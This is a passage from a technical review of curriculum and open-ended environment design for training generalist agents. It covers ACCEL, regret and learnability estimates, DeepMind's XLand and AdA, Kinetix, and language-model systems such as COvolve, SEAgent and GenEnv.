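ACCEL ran on a single graphics card, but it is unclear how much less computation it used than POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues put its number of simulation steps at less than 0.05% of POET's in one passage and less than 0.5% in another. A rough calculation favours the larger figure. With 20 courses, 512 altered copies of each walker and at most 2,000 steps per trial, which is the limit in ACCEL's runs, one iteration of POET takes up to 20 million steps. ACCEL's 2.07 billion steps would be enough for about 100 iterations. If that were only 0.05% of a POET run, the run would have lasted 200,000 iterations, but even Enhanced POET's full run lasted 60,000. Step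 counts also don't show how rarely ACCEL updates its agent. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ACCEL plays every episode to its full length before updating, so it gets far fewer updates from the same number of steps.

### The test on POET's own courses

Parker-Holder and colleagues also rebuilt six of the hardest courses from the 2019 POET paper, using the obstacle sizes shown in its charts. Each of ACCEL's ten agents had 100 attempts at each course. The average success rates on the six courses were 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 12%. Nine of the ten agents finished at least one course at least once.

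Between them, POET's walkers had solved all six courses, but the obstacles on each course were arranged the same way in every attempt. ACCEL's agents faced a new arrangement each time, with obstacles in the same range of sizes. Nobody knows how POET's walkers would have done on those new arrangements. It is also unclear whether any single walker could solve more than one of the six courses. A fairer test would run both kinds of agent on the original arrangements and on new ones.

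Parker-Holder and colleagues think POET's specialists may be able to solve courses that ACCEL's generalist can't, though each specialist risks overfitting to the course it trained on. They think more complex problems may call for both specialists and generalists. The low success rates fit this view but don't establish it, because the specialists' apparent advantage could come entirely from the fixed obstacles.

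### Estimates that track the wrong quantity

ACCEL's agents train where *estimated* regret is high, which may not be where true regret is high. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the usual estimates in JaxNav, a simulation of robots that find their way with laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent always failed to those it always solved, and compared the estimates with what they call learnability:

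learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve. Learnability is 0.25 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero if it always succeeds or always fails.

Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate, so the agent tended to replay levels it could already solve. Positive value loss, the estimate in the original ACCEL, correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions are poor because it sees so little of its surroundings.

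Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before repeating the process. To compare methods, they tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the levels where it did worst. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, all methods had similar averages over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability did best on the worst levels. The same happened in the standard mazes, where most methods were about equal on hand-designed tests.

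This counts against editing as well as against the regret estimates, since Sampling for Learnability beat ACCEL without editing any levels. However, the version of ACCEL in these comparisons used maximum Monte Carlo, the worse of the two estimates that Rutherford and colleagues analysed. Regret itself was still a good way to choose levels. When they calculated it almost exactly, by using only solvable levels, agents trained on high-regret levels did about as well as those trained on levels chosen for learnability.

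Since then, several groups have looked for better scores. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term to positive value loss for errors in predicting how the environment will change, and proves that the right weighting gives a tighter bound on the true regret. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, make a trial update to the agent after it plays a level, measure how far the weights moved, and discard the update. For a small step along the gradient, the improvement on that level is approximately

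‖θnew − θold‖² / α

where θold and θnew are the agent's weights before and after the update and α is the step size. A level that would change the agent a lot gets a high score. In unfamiliar mazes, the average of the middle half of the results was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the strongest earlier method in their tests. Yuan and colleagues present the formula as a motivation only, since real training doesn't consist of single clean gradient steps.

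### When the worst regret cannot fall

Exact regret can mislead too. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that trains in ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. The goal in a T-maze is at the end of the left or right arm, and the agent can't tell which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so the best it can do is guess, for an expected return of zero. The best policy for each particular T-maze earns 1, so regret stays at 1. In an ordinary maze, the best return is 0.9 and failure earns zero, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that seeks the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never get good at ordinary mazes even though it satisfies minimax regret.

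Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, starts with a round of ordinary minimax regret training. In each later round, it freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels the adversary has used so far, removes those levels, and looks for the highest regret among the rest. They proved that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst regret on the others.

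One test of this used a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see the correct lever. In others it has to guess, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. An agent trained by PLR with exact regret practised almost entirely on the guessing levels, and then failed even when it could see the correct lever. An agent trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it could see it, and guessed as well as the PLR agent when it couldn't. ReMiDi also did better with four simulated robots that had to learn to walk despite similar distractions.

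Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to bring out the problem, and they say it has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well on every level, so no regret is irreducible. Imprecise regret estimates also make the problem milder, so more accurate estimates could make stagnation more common. Scoring levels by learnability doesn't prevent the problem in the T-maze either, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, and a success rate of one half gets the highest possible score. ReMiDi requires information about which situations can arise in which levels, and this is rarely available outside simple environments.

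### Rare skills and larger mazes

A generalist also needs skills that few random levels require. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key, so it seldom needs to learn what the key is for. On test mazes where the door blocked the only route, agents trained with PLR did extremely poorly with either of the usual estimates. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability also did poorly, perhaps because it scores levels only by whether the agent succeeded, not by what happened along the way.

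Positive value loss gives a level a high score when the agent does better than predicted, but on a very hard level the agent will usually do worse. Mead and colleagues therefore look for the point the agent reached with the highest predicted return. If the value function predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.8 once the agent has the key, a return of about 0.8 must be achievable, so the regret is at least 0.6 even if the agent then fails. This holds only if the predictions are accurate. To keep inflated predictions from filling the training set with impossible mazes, the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. With this estimate, PLR performed best among the methods that replay random levels.

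Mead and colleagues also returned to PAIRED's idea of training a network to build levels. Their version, DEGen, creates each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the builder gets feedback throughout the episode instead of once at the end. DEGen beat every replay method in the key mazes, and its lead over PLR and ACCEL grew when the training mazes were enlarged from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. In small mazes without keys, replay with the new estimate did about as well. Because DEGen took about four times as long to train, they suggest that replay may be the better choice for those mazes.

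## XLand: one agent trained on hundreds of thousands of games

ACCEL's agents became generalists at one kind of task. In every maze they had to reach the goal square, and on every obstacle course they had to walk forward. XLand, a 3D simulation that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2021, varies the task as well as the terrain.

### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world is the starting position, which includes a landscape of tiles at different heights, often joined by ramps, along with movable objects and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. The game gives every player a goal. The co-players' policies matter because they can turn the same world and goals into a different problem. For example, an agent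 that can score by holding either a purple or a yellow sphere may do better to go for the yellow one if a co-player runs off with the purple one.

Stooke and colleagues built all goals from four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to the players, nine objects and five floor colours, these give 212 basic statements, each of which is true or false at any moment. A goal joins such statements, or their negations, with "and" and "or". One of their examples is:

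(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere) OR (be near a yellow sphere AND see an opponent AND the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

The player earns 1 point for every time step in which the whole expression is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum is 900 points. Two-player hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. With up to three options of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

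At every step, the agent receives its goal, a first-person image and a signal from any object it is holding. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. Without the goal as an input, no single policy could do well on all tasks, because one game may reward the agent for putting a cube on the orange floor and another for keeping the cube off it. The two mazes with a red door conflict in the same way.

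The agent seems to act on this input. Stooke and colleagues took 500 simple tasks and changed the goal partway through the episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when it started with the new goal. It could also switch between different ways of satisfying the same goal. In one test, it was looking for a way to take a black pyramid to the orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Putting the pyramid next to the sphere would also satisfy the goal, and the agent did that instead.

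### How the tasks and agents are selected

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training system therefore adjusts the tasks as the agents learn:

1. **Reinforcement learning.** Each agent trains on its current tasks, and its network changes from second to second.
2. **Task selection.** A generator proposes a task, and the system runs it ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the agent seldom scores highly, the agent usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does poorly.
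3. **Population training.** Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds for accepting tasks. Every so often, the system compares them on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent is clearly better than another, copies of its network and thresholds replace the other's, with small random changes to the thresholds.
4. **Generations.** After some days, the best agent becomes the teacher of a new population. The new networks learn partly by imitating the teacher's choices of action, a technique known as distillation. The teacher also joins the pool of co-players.

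The thresholds can be strict. In one of Stooke and colleagues' examples, the agent must beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. In another, the system rejects a task if the agent scores more than 450 even once.

The first two generations earned points for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. An agent that can't see its reward may learn to leave everything alone, because moving anything risks losing the reward. This scheme encouraged agents to experiment instead. From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward. Their tasks came to include stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer alternative ways to score, although nobody had programmed this shift.

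### How much of this is co-evolution

The worlds came from a process much like POET's, but with only one agent. The agent started in an open room, and its goal was always to get near a particular yellow object. The system mutated the worlds and kept a new one if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. As the agent improved, the worlds developed long routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden goals. Stooke and colleagues then used worlds from all stages of this process in the main experiment.

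In the main experiment, the generator proposes tasks and the filter accepts or rejects them, but tasks have no offspring. The agents and their tasks still influence each other, because the filter responds to the agent's performance, the filter's thresholds evolve, and earlier agents return as co-players. This fits Zong and colleagues' definition of co-evolution, though less closely than POET does.

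Deliberate selection contributed at least as much to the final agent's breadth. POET selects the best walker for a given course, whereas XLand's population training selects the best agent across a validation set of 2,900 combinations of worlds and games. An agent that excelled at one game but forgot many others would do badly. Clune had suggested such a pressure towards generalists two years earlier, and Simione and Nolfi's predators faced a similar one when they had to do well against all 80 prey.

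### Normalised score percentiles

Stooke and colleagues put scores from different games on a common scale by dividing an agent's score for each goal by the best score that a mixture of known agents could achieve. The agent's score was its average over many worlds, playing with the mixture of co-players for which that average was lowest.

They compare only the lower half of the sorted scores, which covers every percentile from 0 to 50. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the score that the agent matches or exceeds in about 90% of games.

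The invented example below has three agents and 100 games.

| | Normalised scores | Average | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 0 in 15 games, 1.0 in 85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent F | 0.7 in all 100 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agent G | 0.6 in 60 games, 1.0 in 40 | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Agent E has the highest average even though it fails completely in 15 games. Under the percentile rule, neither E nor Agent F could replace the other in the population, because F scores higher at the 10th percentile and E scores higher at the other two. But from the third generation on, Stooke and colleagues chose each new teacher by its 10th percentile, so they would have picked F. Agent F also beats Agent G outright, despite a lower average, because G's perfect scores are all in the upper half of its results, which the rule ignores.

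A normalised score of 1.0 means that an agent matches the known agents, not that it plays perfectly. If all known agents are poor at a game, a mediocre new agent can score above 1.0.

### What the final agent could do

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and last generation trained for 200 billion steps on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Combined with different co-players, these made 3.4 million tasks. DeepMind tested the agents on 1,678 new combinations of worlds and games, each with seven kinds of co-player. It had excluded all the test worlds and games from training, including versions of the games with the colours swapped.

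| Test result | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| 50th percentile | 79% | 112% |

In most of the remaining 5% of tasks, the agent had to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a certain floor, which people couldn't do either. In one task, a physics bug put the object out of reach. The final agent therefore scored in every test task that a human could solve.

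An agent counts as scoring in a task if it earns one point out of a possible 900, however, which is far from mastery. The second-generation agent already scored in 91% of tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was less than a third of the final agent's. Stooke and colleagues describe a game in which the agent earns points while a sphere is neither in its grip nor on the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth- and fifth-generation agents both count as having scored in this game. The fourth lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring briefly each time it fell. The fifth threw it up the slope and often trapped it against a wall, which earned points for the rest of the episode.

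Choosing tasks to suit the agent made the largest difference in the later generations. When Stooke and colleagues sampled tasks uniformly instead, the 10th percentile fell by about 65%. Replacing population training with eight separate agents lowered it by about 20%, and also using a simpler network lowered it by roughly another 30%. Uniform sampling hurt performance far more here than in ACCEL's mazes.

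The agents also kept old skills as they learned new ones. Stooke and colleagues had 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in its training, play hide-and-seek against each other in 1,000 worlds per pairing. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, without the forgetting that often occurs in competitive co-evolution. Hide-and-seek was not one of the training games, so the agents must have learned the skills for it in other games.

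### Failures and fine-tuning

The claim about scoring in every solvable task applies only to the automatically generated tests. On 42 tasks designed by people, the final agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible result, but it never scored in some of them. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. In worlds with a chasm, it fell in and got stuck, probably because no training world contained a place it couldn't get out of. It also failed to lead a co-player to a certain floor, even though the co-player was programmed to follow it. Like Barba and colleagues' walkers, the agent coped best with new combinations of things it had seen in training.

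Stooke and colleagues trained copies of the agent further on individual hand-designed tasks for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. The average score on these tasks rose from 39% to 77% of the upper limit of 900 points, and one copy learned to lead the co-player to the right floor. Networks trained from scratch in the same way reached only 9%, and most never scored. Because each copy trained on only one task, the result shows that a generalist is a good starting point for making specialists, but not that one agent could reach 77% on all the tasks.

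### Adapting during the test

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), tests whether an agent can improve at a new task without further training. Its agent, AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Its network's weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over from one trial to the next, so it can try something, fail and do better next time.

In the new version of XLand, the rules also vary, so AdA has more to discover. In one game, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide such rules, and a wrong combination may use up an object the agent needs. AdA improved with repeated trials on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans' display lagged. People could solve a few tasks that AdA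 couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand.

The researchers also tested how task variety affected AdA by comparing a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents of the same size did better with the larger pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger of the two networks gained more. This suggests larger networks are more prone to overfitting, even with 200 million tasks.

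An agent can benefit from a larger task pool without playing every task in it. AdA's main single-player run used the larger pool and lasted 100 billion steps. Since a trial takes at least 75 steps, AdA played at most about 1.3 billion trials, enough to cover about 5% of the pool if it never repeated a task. The larger pool probably helps by giving the agent fewer repeats and a wider mix of tasks.

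Larger networks also did better, over a range from 6 million to 265 million parameters in the main part of the network. The improvement was greatest on the tasks where agents did worst and when they had more trials. A larger network helped less when the training tasks were simpler, even with the same number of tasks. Selecting tasks by estimated regret, as in PLR, worked better than XLand's comparison with a baseline policy, and both worked far better than uniform sampling.

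### Kinetix: many bodies, one goal

XLand's players always move in the same way. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also varies the body, in a two-dimensional physics simulation made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. A level might contain a walking robot, a car, a pinball machine or a random contraption. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one. An agent that is good at Kinetix therefore has broad skill at pursuing a single goal.

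They trained agents on tens of millions of random levels, for 5 billion steps, and tested them on 74 levels designed by people. Agents trained on small levels solved most of the small test levels at the first attempt. Agents solved fewer of the medium levels, and progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. Random large levels are more likely to be impossible, so a smaller share of the training is useful. Agents trained on unselected large levels did worse on the tests than a policy that acted at random.

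Selecting levels by learnability, as Rutherford and colleagues proposed, beat random sampling at every size. PLR and ACCEL did not significantly improve results in preliminary tests. However, Matthews and colleagues scored levels for PLR with maximum Monte Carlo, which Rutherford and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to useful levels. A better estimate of regret might have changed the result.

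Kinetix also qualifies Triebold and Yaman's finding about robots, because its agent observes every shape and joint, whereas their controllers received no information about the body. Matthews and colleagues trained one agent to control seven standard simulated robots, and it controlled all of them competently. It trained for 500 million steps, compared with 100 million for each specialist, so it learned more slowly than a specialist on any one robot but used less training than the seven specialists combined. On some robots, training on the others helped.

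General training could also succeed where direct training failed, as it had in POET. In one level, a car must first back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent had never seen the level but solved it in about 5% of attempts, and solved it reliably after a little extra practice. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was an exception, occurring in only 2 of the 74 levels.

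A general agent with one network can still lose old skills when its training no longer requires them. In a single run, Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and its performance on medium levels fell during the last phase.

### How many environments, and how different

Since 2025, researchers have run similar scaling experiments on language models that reason, write code or use software tools. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. Performance jumped between 10 and 500 environments and improved more slowly after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But a smaller gain was to be expected, since the second step added only 10 environments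 and the first added 25.

The number of environments matters separately from the amount of data. *RLVE* (2025) describes environments that can each generate unlimited problems, yet four language models all did better on 50 held-out environments after training on a larger collection. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, although neither training set included mathematics.

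*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments with different rules. Training on more tasks in one environment improves an agent's expected score there but may not improve its average over many environments. By this standard, the first XLand had an enormous number of tasks but only one set of physical rules, and AdA's version added environments with different rules.

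The variety in training has to match the kind of breadth researchers want. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this with simulated robots that handle objects. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With new objects, robots trained by either method initially did worse than before the extra training, and only one method recovered as scenes were added. Training with more objects, in one scene each, helped with new objects once there were enough of them. Under the better method, robots trained on one or four objects still did worse on new ones than before the extra training, but those trained on eight did better.

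A single way of learning may not suit every environment either. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) cites work in which no single strategy could handle all cases as environments became more diverse, although the best achievable performance kept rising. It recommends choosing or combining strategies to suit each environment, which would again create a kind of portfolio, but of training methods instead of agents.

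Too much variety can also make an agent worse at learning later on. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent makes a target object by combining others in the right order. They could separately vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe. When the first set of tasks varied more in any of these ways, agents started a second set with a success rate closer to the one they had reached on the first. When the recipe structures varied more, training on the second set also did more to preserve or improve performance on the first.

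Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets in succession. A little variety helped the agents learn each new set, but with a lot of variety they stopped improving on new sets, while still getting better at old ones they no longer practised. Agents with larger networks had the same problem, as did agents trained with algorithms designed for continual learning and agents in Kinetix.

XLand's generations may be a partial remedy, because each one starts with new networks. When Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, the fifth still did better. AdA's developers likewise found that a new network taught by an older one of the same size could do much better than its teacher, even when they counted the teacher's training as part of the student's.

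## Language models that write the environments: COvolve and computer-use agents

XLand's generator could combine only the relations, objects and floors that its designers built in. A language model can write environments as programs, as in OMNI-EPIC, so it can add kinds of challenge that nobody listed in advance. In newer systems, the agent is often also a language model, or a program that a language model wrote. Such an agent starts with broad knowledge from pre-training on text and code, so if it is a generalist, co-evolution may not be the main reason.

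### How COvolve works

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write both levels and policies in Python. They ran the system in three domains: mazes with keys and locked doors, two-dimensional navigation around rectangular obstacles, and city driving in a simulator called CARLA. From a simple first level, COvolve repeats these steps:

1. **New policy.** GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the policy with the largest share in the current mixture (see step 3). COvolve tests them on the newest level only and keeps the best.
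2. **Cross-evaluation.** COvolve runs every policy on every level for 100 episodes and enters the success rates in a matrix.
3. **Mixture.** It computes how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate on any level is as high as possible.
4. **New level.** GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the newest level, and COvolve keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i on level j, and pᵢ is the probability of using policy i, step 3 solves

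max over p of [ min over j of Σ pᵢ mᵢⱼ ]

The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player picks policies and the other picks levels. At the start of each episode, the system draws one policy at random from the mixture and uses it until the episode ends.

Step 4 favours the level with the lowest return. The same rule led Dennis and colleagues' adversary to make the hopping robot's task impossible. COvolve avoids this with hand-written checks that every level has a solution. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest that a future version could use regret instead.

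A COvolve level is a program that rearranges its obstacles or traffic every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one arrangement, as a POET walker can. But step 1 is as narrow as POET's training, because a new policy's score depends on a single level. COvolve deals with forgetting by keeping the old policies in the mixture.

### What an equilibrium mixture can do

Suppose there are two policies, and each solves only its own level.

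| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the system uses policy 1 with probability p, it succeeds with probability p on level 1 and 1 − p on level 2. The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, which raises the worst-case success rate from 0 to 0.5. The average over both levels is still 0.5, the same as for either specialist alone, because the system uses the wrong specialist half of the time. With ten such specialists and ten levels, an even mixture would succeed only 10% of the time on each level.

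So a worst-case guarantee doesn't require a generalist. The draw uses no information about the level. A program that recognised the level first, like the switching policy that Bolouri and colleagues trained, could score 1.0 on both levels with the same two policies.

The equilibrium does favour a generalist if one already exists. A third policy that scored 0.7 on both levels would get all the weight in the mixture, since giving any to the specialists would lower the worst-case score. With ten specialists, a policy that succeeded just 15% of the time on every level would be enough to displace them all. However, step 1 would discard such a policy if another candidate did better on the newest level.

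### Results in mazes, navigation and driving

The levels became harder in all three domains. The mazes grew larger and required several keys in a set order, the navigation arenas filled with narrow corridors and dead ends, and the driving levels added dense traffic, parked cars and drivers who braked suddenly. Sygkounas and colleagues compared the mixture with the latest policy alone on all the levels produced so far. The latest policy tended to do worse on earlier levels, while the mixture kept its performance. The mixture also did better on average when it gave weight to more than one policy.

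In the main maze run, though, the latest policy had the best average across all the levels of any single policy. It is a planner based on A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It reads the whole grid, identifies which doors and keys might matter, plans a complete route, takes the first step, and then plans again. Like the left-hand rule that ACCEL's agents followed, such a program can handle many unfamiliar mazes. In a second run, the latest policy was the best single policy in the navigation domain instead.

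Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies on three standard mazes and a second CARLA town, none of which appeared in the co-evolution. The new town has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections. The scores are averages over two runs, and the "equal mixture" uses all of a run's policies equally often.

| Test level | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
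| Six connected rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| One key and one door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| New town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The perfect maze scores show that some of the policies work outside the levels they evolved on, but these mazes are much easier than the evolved ones, with at most one key and one locked door. The scores also give no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to the latest policy. The mixture did better in the new town, but with only two runs and a standard deviation of 0.09 for the latest policy, the difference could be chance. The equal mixture's 0.13 is the average success rate of all the policies in a run, so most of them must have done very badly there, and any breadth COvolve produced was in a few good policies.

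### SEAgent: from specialists to one generalist

COvolve leaves its policies separate, but a single agent can learn from several specialists by imitating them, much as each generation in XLand learned from a teacher. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with agents that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. It used five programs: VS Code (a code editor), GIMP (an image editor), Impress (for presentations), VLC (a media player) and Writer (a word processor). Every agent started as a copy of UI-TARS, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters.

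The programs stay the same during training, but the tasks adapt to the agent:

1. One model describes what is on the screen. A second model, the task writer, uses the description to write a short guidebook to the program and a first set of about 150 basic tasks.
2. The agent attempts the tasks. A judge model goes through all the screenshots from each attempt and marks every action as right or wrong.
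3. Reinforcement learning makes the right actions more likely, and a penalty steers the agent away from the wrong ones.
4. The task writer adds what happened to the guidebook, then writes harder and more varied tasks that suit the agent's current ability.

Sun and colleagues stopped after three rounds because progress had levelled off. They then compared several ways of covering all five programs, using tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark for computer use. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the "specialists" column uses a different agent for each program.

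| Program | Starting model | One agent trained on all five | Specialists | Specialists distilled into one agent | Distilled agent after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 13.0 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 30.4 | 40.5 |
| GIMP | 23.1 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| Impress | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| VLC | 11.8 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 35.3 |
| Writer | 4.4 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 31.8 |
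| Average | 11.3 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 34.5 |

Training one agent on all five programs from the start gave slightly worse results than training specialists, although it did better on GIMP. Sun and colleagues also tried distillation, collecting 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists and training a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The distilled agent was worse still, but after reinforcement learning on all five programs, it overtook the specialists on every one.

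The same kind of joint training therefore worked better when it started from the distilled agent than from the original model. Sun and colleagues report that the original model struggled to learn in several programs at once, and that the distilled agent had learned better planning and knowledge of each program from the specialists' attempts. The distilled agent also produced more successful attempts for reinforcement learning to build on, since it could already complete 18% of the Impress tasks, compared with 4% for the original model.

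The final agent's lead over the specialists is only 2.3 percentage points. The Writer scores are consistent with a set of 23 test tasks, with each score averaged over three runs. If so, the final agent's lead on Writer would be about 22 successes in 69 attempts, against 20. The final agent also benefited from more total training, because it drew on five specialists' runs before its own. Still, one agent matched or beat a whole portfolio, which no POET walker came close to doing.

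The test tasks differed from those the task writer had produced but used the same five programs. The results therefore show breadth across familiar software, but not how the agent would do in a new program. People completed 74.5% of the test tasks.

### Why agents in an auction stayed narrow

The members of a portfolio can also work on one task together by taking turns. In *Economy of Minds*, all agents use the same frozen language model and differ only in their written instructions. At each step, every agent whose instructions apply to the situation bids for the turn. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the task. If an agent pays 5 for its turn and leaves the work in a state for which the next agent pays 7, the first agent makes a profit of 2. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes altered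 copies of the richest ones.

In a test with questions about company finances, most agents could use only one of four tools, such as a search engine for company filings. The researchers added one agent with all four tools to see whether it would take over. Its numbers rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one for the rest of the run. The filings specialists and the web search specialists each grew to roughly five to eight agents.

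This is partly because the specialists' instructions became more exact, while the generalist's filled with general precautions, such as covering every year in a trend, preferring company-wide totals and tracing each number to its source. An auction rewards an agent only for the turns it wins, and broad access lets an agent enter more auctions without helping it win them. POET's transfers have the same effect because they select the best walker for each course.

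The generalist could change only its instructions, because its language model was frozen. SEAgent's generalist could also change its weights, so it could gain skills without carrying a growing list of rules. The finance questions also came in a stream that did not respond to the agents, although the agents adapted to the questions and to each other.

The portfolio answered 60% of the finance questions after training, compared with 45% for a single agent that used the same model and all the tools. On mathematics problems, the portfolio's best run scored 57.0% and its average run scored 43.9%, compared with 51.9% for the single agent. Competing narrow agents could therefore outperform one broad agent, though not reliably.

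### Tasks of matching difficulty

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, kept a single agent and trained a second language model to write its tasks. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. The task writer produces a batch of variations on a task, the agent attempts them, and the task writer receives a reward of

exp(−β(p − ½)²)

where p is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from one half. Because p(1 − p) equals ¼ − (p − ½)², the tasks that earn the highest reward are also those with the highest learnability, the measure that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose levels. Guo and colleagues proved, for a simplified case where every attempt either succeeds or fails, that the expected squared size of a training update is proportional to p(1 − p), up to constant factors.

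At first the agent solved about 14% of the generated tasks. Its success rate then rose and mostly stayed between 40% and 60%, as intended. By the sixth pass through training, the agent's answers were 49% longer, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. To protect old skills, the agent also kept training on its earlier attempts.

They tested the agent on five benchmarks.

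| Benchmark | Type of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank | Using software tools | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that need several steps | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | | 33.0 | 53.6 |

The average was higher than the 48.8 scored by a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. The gains were uneven, with very little improvement on trip planning. For ALFWorld, Guo and colleagues used the official validation set but split each task into single steps, so 54.5 is a score on single steps, not the share of household tasks the agent could complete from start to finish. Some of the generated tasks took their target actions from benchmarks, so the agent had probably trained on material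 similar to at least part of the tests.

Many other systems now adapt tasks to a language model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than twenty methods in which agents and environments drive each other's improvement. In two of them, SPADE and EvoEnv, a single model writes the environments and solves them. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a model alternates between planting bugs in real software and repairing them. SCOPE trains an agent to converse with simulated users and keeps earlier versions of those users so that the agent doesn't overfit to the latest one, much like a hall of fame in predator-prey coevolution.

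### Agents in unfamiliar worlds

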